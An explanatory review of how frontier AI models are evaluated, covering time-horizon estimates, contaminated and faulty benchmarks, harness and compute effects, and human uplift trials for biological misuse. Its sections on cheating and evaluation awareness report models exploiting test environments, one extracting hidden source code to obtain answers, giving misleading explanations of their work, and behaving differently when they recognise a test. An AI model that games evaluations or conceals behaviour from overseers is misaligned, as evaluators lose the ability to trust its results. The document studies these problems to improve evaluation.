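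Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily above that. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This also casts doubt on 80% horizons like the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, because where two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, a slight change in success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

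METR has few long tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results almost as well as one of 60.

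METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, at 16 hours or more. The same day, it added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated, and it endorsed none of these figures.

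### Contaminated and faulty questions

A model trained on a test's questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. If a model has memorised a fraction *c* of the answers and would get a fraction *a* of the rest right, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. For example, a model that has memorised 20% of the answers and would get 40% of the rest right scores 52%. Evaluators can work out *a* from the score only if they know *c*, and they usually don't, because developers seldom publish what their models were trained on.

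The simplest protection is to keep the questions private. METR runs its private tasks only through companies that promise not to keep the data. Public benchmarks lack this protection, and when they are built on real events, a model can also learn about those events from other sources. ExploitBench uses browser flaws found after 2023, and a model trained in 2026 may well have read about some of them.

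Some questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real projects. In each one, a model has to repair a piece of software, and automated tests check the repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, which means at least 16% of the whole set is faulty. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI audited the problems where faults were most likely. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

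Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors don't cancel out. A model that works out its own correct repair may fail a badly written test, while one that remembers the official repair will pass. Near the top of the ranking, where most of the remaining failures are on faulty problems, memory can affect a model's position more than skill does. Faulty tasks are a particular problem in evaluations of dangerous capabilities because they make a model look less able than it is. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible to pass, a model that scores 88% has passed nearly all the tasks it could.

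### Tasks that miss the real obstacle

A technically sound test can still measure the wrong thing. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has fully written down. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of its own staff's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain infrastructure code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what models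 can do in practice, because evaluators who need automatic scoring end up choosing tidy tasks.

METR estimated that Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans at least 16 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeeded less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. The size of this gap is uncertain because the models were different and OpenAI estimated the human times rather than measuring them, but its direction agrees with METR's own findings.

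How much Naam's criticism matters depends on the threat model. It weighs most against forecasts that AI will soon do whole jobs. Some attacks on software are themselves well-defined problems, and an automatically scored test can resemble those fairly closely. In biology, a test made of written questions can overstate or understate the danger. A model that answers them well may add little danger if laboratory skill is the true bottleneck. But an attacker who can get around that bottleneck, say by recruiting someone with the skill, may still get help with the remaining steps from a model that fails the questions.

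### When the best models exhaust a test

The other failures distort a score. When the best models get nearly everything right, the score no longer shows how capable they are. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described METR's enlarged task set as nearly exhausted within weeks of the set's release. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tried to measure how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the usual curve no longer fitted the results well.

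UK AISI had the same problem with its shorter security tasks. It uses them to estimate an 80% time horizon, but only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six every time. UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the allowance on the range. Without that limit, models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit lets it compare new models with old ones, but the results understate what the new ones can do.

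A made-up example shows how an exhausted test affects arguments about safety. Suppose that 99% of models with some dangerous ability would pass a test, and that only 5% of models without it would. Passing then multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by about 20, and failing divides them by 95. A few years later, models have improved so much that 95% of those without the ability pass too. Passing now multiplies the odds by only 1.04, so a high score barely supports a critic's claim that a model is dangerous. Failing would still be reassuring, but the best models no longer fail, so their developers can't use the test to rule the danger out.

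At that point developers can add safeguards as a precaution or build a harder test. UK AISI is working on ranges with active defenders. Harder tests are slow to make, partly because they need a human baseline. A single timed attempt at a 16-hour task takes a professional two working days, and evaluators need several people who succeed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, assessed abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker where a task called for judgement. They did worse than people at scoring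 philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

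## Why a score can understate or overstate what a model can do

To test a model, evaluators have to give it a prompt, usually some tools, and software that carries out its actions and returns the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this setup a "harness". Evaluators also limit how much computing the model can use, and they may leave its safeguards on. A score measures the model and these conditions together, so changing any of them can change the score.

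### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

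The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model has to write visible notes of anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each move:

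| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected the score far more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 in full compared with $26,000.

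OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

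ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. For an evaluation of dangerous abilities, the harness that produces the higher score is usually the better guide, because someone misusing a model would use whatever setup works best.

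### More computing, more attempts

Even the wording of a question can make a score understate what a model can do. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can tell a test from real use. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same set of questions, chosen because it worked well on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately and found that the fixed set had understated the ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

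UK AISI has measured how the computing budget affects results in several studies. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, UK AISI worked with Irregular to give models up to 50 million tokens per security task. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further point took more tokens than the last. On the 32-step network range, no model completed the attack with less than 30 million tokens.

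The token budget also affects time horizons. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models' 80% horizon on its shorter security tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also made better use of the extra tokens. Over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the smaller budget also understated how fast models were improving.

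Extra computing helps much less on some other tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets that evaluators usually allow with larger ones. The gains are averages across six models:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
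| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Gains on the two programming tests were small, probably because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget more than 600 times as large barely helped. UK AISI suggests that extra computing is most useful where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also reports that gains from extra computing shrink and eventually stop. Evaluators can find the point where gains stop only by testing beyond it. If the score is still rising when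 the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit many answers to the same question and counted a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 9.3 points when the software only acknowledged each answer, and 25.2 points when it marked each one right or wrong. Such feedback is realistic for an attack on software but much less so for scientific advice, where a person may not know which of ten answers to trust. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most of the tests, so counting any correct answer as a success can overstate how useful a model would be to someone who can't recognise the right one.

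A low success rate can still be a concern when attempts are cheap. Irregular recommends calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. UK AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. If 5% of such runs succeeded, each success would cost about $200, which many criminals could afford.

The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to match their effort to what a realistic attacker could manage. It also recommends leaving a margin, or treating the result as valid only for a limited time, because users often find better prompts and tools within months of a release. Evaluators still have to judge who the attacker is, since a budget that seems excessive for a lone amateur might be small for a government.

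### What a refusal does to an ability score

Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, refuses 40 and solves 45 of the other 60. If refusals count as failures, its score is 45%, but it solved 75% of the tasks it attempted. Without refusals, it could have scored anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the 40 it could solve. Evaluators can't assume it would have solved 75% of them, because models tend to refuse the most dangerous requests, which may also be the hardest. OpenAI's playbook therefore calls for evaluators to report the number of results affected by refusals. Even that count may miss cases where a model gives a deliberately vague answer instead of openly refusing.

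Developers avoid this problem by testing versions that rarely or never refuse requests, such as the helpful-only models that OpenAI gave SecureBio. The Forum argues that ordinary safety training hides abilities that even attackers with few resources could reach through jailbreaks or simple retraining. It says developers may also train the test version further on the dangerous skill, to learn what an attacker could achieve by doing the same. The test version should otherwise be as close as possible to the model the company will release, because a score from a very different version might not apply to the released model.

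### When a model cheats

Cheating can make a score overstate what a model can do. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted a model as cheating if it exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method that the task forbade. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

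METR's usual rule is to count a cheating run as a failure. The 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on that choice:

| How METR counted cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a set of long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators leave those attempts out. The tasks could therefore be far beyond the model's 50% horizon, well within it or right at it, respectively.

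None of the three ways to handle cheating runs is satisfactory. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding cheating runs would be reasonable if they were random, but for Sol it removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate of more than 270 hours was also far longer than METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR therefore concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement.

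METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgment may well have been right, but it relied partly on the developer's figures, even though the test was meant to provide independent evidence.

Not all later models cheat this often. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in Gray Swan's tests on 25 scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A ranking that doesn't correct for differences this large could put a model ahead mainly because it cheats more.

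### Reading the transcripts

A final score doesn't show whether a model cheated, so evaluators have to read the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. METR's first count of GPT-5.4's successful runs implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of these runs, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

A better detection system flagged 11 answers that a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had reached in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems to see whether the model could solve them legitimately. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have slightly understated the model's ability.

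Transcripts can also reveal faults in the test. OpenAI's staff looked at how Sol played ARC-AGI-3 and worked out that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning. A missing file or an unreliable tool can make a capable model fail too. A model that completes a practice attack but makes a mistake when reporting the flag gets the same zero as one that never gets started, although a user could correct the mistake in seconds. The Forum advises evaluators to distinguish between faults that are easy to fix, obstacles that only some attackers could overcome, and real limits on the model's ability.

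Reading the transcripts is expensive. A full METR evaluation of one model, with six runs of each of 228 tasks, produces 1,368 transcripts. If a specialist spent 15 minutes on each, this would take 342 hours, or more than eight working weeks. At $100 an hour, each transcript would cost $25 to read, well above the roughly $10 in computing for one of UK AISI's large runs. Evaluators can save money by reading a sample, but if a model cheats in 2% of runs, a random sample of 50 transcripts has a 36% chance of containing no cheating.

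Another model can read every transcript and flag suspicious ones for people to check, but those people can still be misled. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a review of solutions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanation sounded so honest that peralice first suspected a fault in the grader, then found that the numbers in the code differed from those in the explanation. A reviewer who had read only the explanation would have overruled a correct verdict.

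### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, often using another model as judge. *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, includes instructions for rating a transcript from 1 to 7, with 4 or more counting as awareness. Li and colleagues regard such remarks as a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, supports this. In 6.5% of the turns Anthropic examined, the model's internal activity suggested awareness but its text did not. The text showed awareness in only 1.1%.

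Li and colleagues instead showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them which were which. The models rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choice of real transcripts affected the result, because every model found conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 especially lifelike. The study measured what models can recognise when asked, which may differ from what they consider unprompted.

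Anthropic now reports a rate of evaluation awareness based on a model's internal activity. A judge scores each behavioural test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness appeared to influence a specific choice. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 puts the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more at 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

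Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which OpenAI compared a test with real use, checking whether six models respected warnings while doing programming work. The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and, mistakenly, in 5% to 24% of comparable real cases. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but the study shows that awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is.

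A model's awareness that it is being tested is a more direct problem for conclusions about its behaviour than for those about its ability. If a model solves a hard security task without cheating, it has the skill, whether or not it thought it was being tested. But if it behaves well, evaluators still need to know whether it would do the same outside the test. A model might also underperform on purpose, although OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found little sign of this in GPT-5.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

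### How far better tests and training help

Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, and have made some progress. OpenAI builds simulations from anonymised real conversations, but it warns that a model may still detect inconsistencies in the simulated tools. It also reports that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with a model's awareness of being tested and see how its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hua and co-authors, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity. After the adjustment, the model behaved in a test as it did with real users. The method can therefore work when researchers know what behaviour to expect, but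 with a new commercial model they don't.

Anthropic's results with its own models are mixed. When it suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, with little effect on most other tests, according to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The same post notes that the method reduced the model's written mentions of testing more than its unspoken awareness, so the true effect may be larger. AllThings.How reports that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic described the effects of awareness in Opus 4.8 as modest.

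Further training could in principle make a model behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, and Anthropic asks for this in its published constitution for Claude. The evidence that training achieves this is weak, and a recent experiment by peralice suggests otherwise. The models worked on a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test would reveal little about what Fable 5.2 does elsewhere.

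Comparing tests with records of real use avoids much of this difficulty, but only the developer has those records, and they may not include the rarest and most serious kinds of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. It believes ordinary tests before release cannot check for this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

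## Measuring how much a model helps a person do harm

A capability score describes what a model does with the tools its evaluators gave it. An attacker would already have the internet, textbooks and perhaps colleagues, so the danger a model adds depends on how much better the attacker does with it than with those resources alone. Researchers call this improvement uplift, and to measure it they must also find out how people do without the model.

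A red-team transcript may contain an alarming explanation of part of a dangerous process, but it doesn't show whether a person could have found the same explanation in a library. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, concluded that the troubling answers testers got from two models mostly repeated material from the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that the internet held more dangerous information than the company had realised. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending once harmful text appears, without testing whether a person could have used it or found it elsewhere.

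A high test score often comes without a comparison to what a person could do without the model, and it doesn't show how much of the model's ability a user would gain. In one of its 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested the model alone as a stand-in for a novice using it. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, fewer than the 27 that Anthropic had set as its level of concern. This method assumes that a novice would ask the model the right questions and report its answers accurately.

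### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed at a task with the model, and p₀ the share who succeed with only their other resources. Researchers can express uplift in two ways:

difference = p₁ − p₀  and  ratio = p₁ / p₀

If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 5%, the difference is four percentage points and the ratio is 5. If another raises it from 40% to 60%, the difference is 20 points and the ratio is 1.5. If 1,000 people tried, the first model would add 40 successes and the second 200. The ratio shows how much a model changes a rare ability, but estimating the added harm requires the difference and the number of people likely to try. The starting rate also limits the ratio, which can't exceed 2.5 when 40% of people succeed unaided.

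Vaccaro and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, propose the ratio as the standard measure of what they call harmful capability uplift. They write it as U = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H that of people without it, so it applies to scores as well as success rates. Their framework asks for at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Including the model alone lets researchers calculate a second ratio:

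S = HAI / max(H, AI)

If S is above 1, people and the model do better together than either does alone. If S is below 1, at least one of them does better alone. When the model does better alone, the uplift measured in the trial probably understates what people could achieve once they learned to use the model well.

If nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made an otherwise incapable person dangerous, which calls for the closest scrutiny. The warning is unreliable in a small trial. If the model is useless and everyone has a 5% chance of success, then with ten people in each group there is still a 24% chance that nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it.

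They also argue that the ratio allows comparisons between studies that use different measures, because it has no units. This is too optimistic for scores, because the ratio depends on the marking scheme. If one group averages 20 marks out of 100 and the other 50, the ratio is 2.5. But if ten of those marks are for steps that everybody gets right, a scheme that left them out would give 10 and 40. The ratio would then be 4, although the difference would still be 30 marks.

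### Trials with written plans and answers

The first controlled studies appeared in early 2024 and used models that companies have since replaced. Mouton and colleagues organised 12 teams of three researchers, who played attackers in four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on the team's written plan. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, and no plan was good enough to carry out. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

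The study had too few teams to rule out a moderate benefit. The published figures imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. One of the models refused so many questions that its teams went back to searching the web, so the study partly measured that model's safeguards. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a model. Three extra teams, all with a model, took part in one scenario. Two knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was experienced in jailbreaking and came first, but it did so mainly by reading published research, and fewer specialists scored its plan.

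OpenAI gave 100 people five research tasks each, to do alone within five hours. Half were experts with doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each half, OpenAI randomly chose who could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4. It raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students on a ten-point scale. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes, but OpenAI notes that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology or because only they had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse to answer, and the study's design can't separate these explanations. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin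 of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either the RAND or the OpenAI findings as conclusive.

Anthropic found a much larger effect in 2025. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used basic internet resources, while others used a Claude model with its safeguards removed as well. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had eight to ten people each and that the consultancy Deloitte did the grading. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Only the result for Opus 4 was statistically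 significant. People with the Claude 4 models also made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

These ratios vary considerably between trials. A review of published studies by Vaccaro and colleagues lists a ratio of 2.1 from the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 1.5 for the same model in the Opus 4 trial, although both trials asked for the same kind of plan. For Opus 4, it lists 2.5 for planning and 1.82 for a virology task in a later system card. With about ten people per group, one unusually able participant can noticeably shift the average.

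Anthropic has since run two trials with Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios, and described them in the model's April 2026 system card. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reports that participants in the virology trial earned 27% of the marks on average without a model and 68% with Mythos Preview working as an agent. That is a difference of 41 points and a ratio of 2.5; a perfect score would have given a ratio of 3.7. Participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. That many errors suggests that most of the protocols written with Mythos Preview would still have failed.

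Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology tasks that can be done on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert results were available for four of the eight task sets, and on three of these the novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

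### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help with practical work. The eight-week trial took place in a laboratory between June and August 2025, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks chosen to represent skills needed to produce a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their results did not know who had used a model.

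The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) did. The ratio of the model group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes would have given the model group the higher rate.

Other results favoured the model group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. On a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

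Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to a model multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any improvement at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. Still, taken together, the results make a modest benefit more likely than no benefit.

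The chat records help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong answers on a task that required exact genetic sequences, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

| Study | Groups | Outcome | Ratio |
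|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 8 teams with a model, 4 without | Viability of an attack plan | 0.94 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 people with the model, 50 without | Quality of written answers | 1.15 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 people in each | Score for an acquisition plan | 2.5 |
| Zhang | Novices with and without models | Accuracy on computer tasks | 4.16 |
| Hong and colleagues | 77 people with models, 76 without | Completion of core laboratory tasks | 0.79 |

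The last two studies used models of the same generation. Zhang's 95% interval starts at 2.63, almost exactly where the laboratory trial's interval ends. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the people differed, but it suggests that models helped novices much more with answering questions than with practical work.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect that really exists. To compare two success rates, researchers need roughly this number of people in each group:

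n = (1.96 + z)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z depends on the desired power (0.84 for 80% and 1.64 for 95%). Suppose a model raises the success rate from 5% to 10%. For 80% power, the first term is 2.8², or about 7.85. The bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025, so the study needs about 430 people per group.

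| Success without and with the model | Ratio | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2 | 2,300 | 3,800 |
| 5% and 10% | 2 | 430 | 715 |
| 5% and 15% | 3 | 140 | 230 |
| 5% and 25% | 5 | 46 | 76 |
| 20% and 40% | 2 | 80 | 130 |

Detecting a doubling in the success rate takes more people the lower the starting rate is, so a doubling from 1% takes far more than one from 5% or 20%, because rare successes provide little information. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would be enough to detect. The actual rates were far lower, and a trial of that size would detect a rise from 5% to 10% only about one time in five. The researchers calculated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds,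 which from their baseline means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

The null result therefore doesn't show that models had no effect, but it does limit how large the effect could have been. The interval for the main outcome ends at 2.62, so a fivefold increase is very unlikely but a doubling remains possible. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance which uplift would be too large, and claim safety only if the results rule it out. They suggest 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. Detecting that ratio from a 5% baseline with that power takes 76 people per group, almost exactly the size of the laboratory trial. The trial was large enough by that standard, but a model that doubled the number of people capable of an attack would still pass.

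A trial with 430 people per group would be very expensive. If all 860 attended the 39 sessions, they would spend about 134,000 hours in the laboratory. Small trials are more practical when graders award marks, because marks give more information about each participant than a record of success or failure. This is why Anthropic could detect a large difference between groups of about ten. If it had recorded only success or failure, then even if nobody succeeded without the model, five out of ten people would have had to succeed with it for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

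### What the trials miss

Like other tests of biological risk, these trials use harmless stand-in tasks. Participants in the laboratory trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. A model might help more or less with those parts of the work than with the tasks in the trial. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether uplift on a stand-in task predicts uplift on another task. They set the minimum acceptable correlation at 0.25, which would explain only about 6% of the variation. Researchers can run this check on pairs of harmless tasks, but not on the most dangerous tasks, because uplift on those will never be measured.

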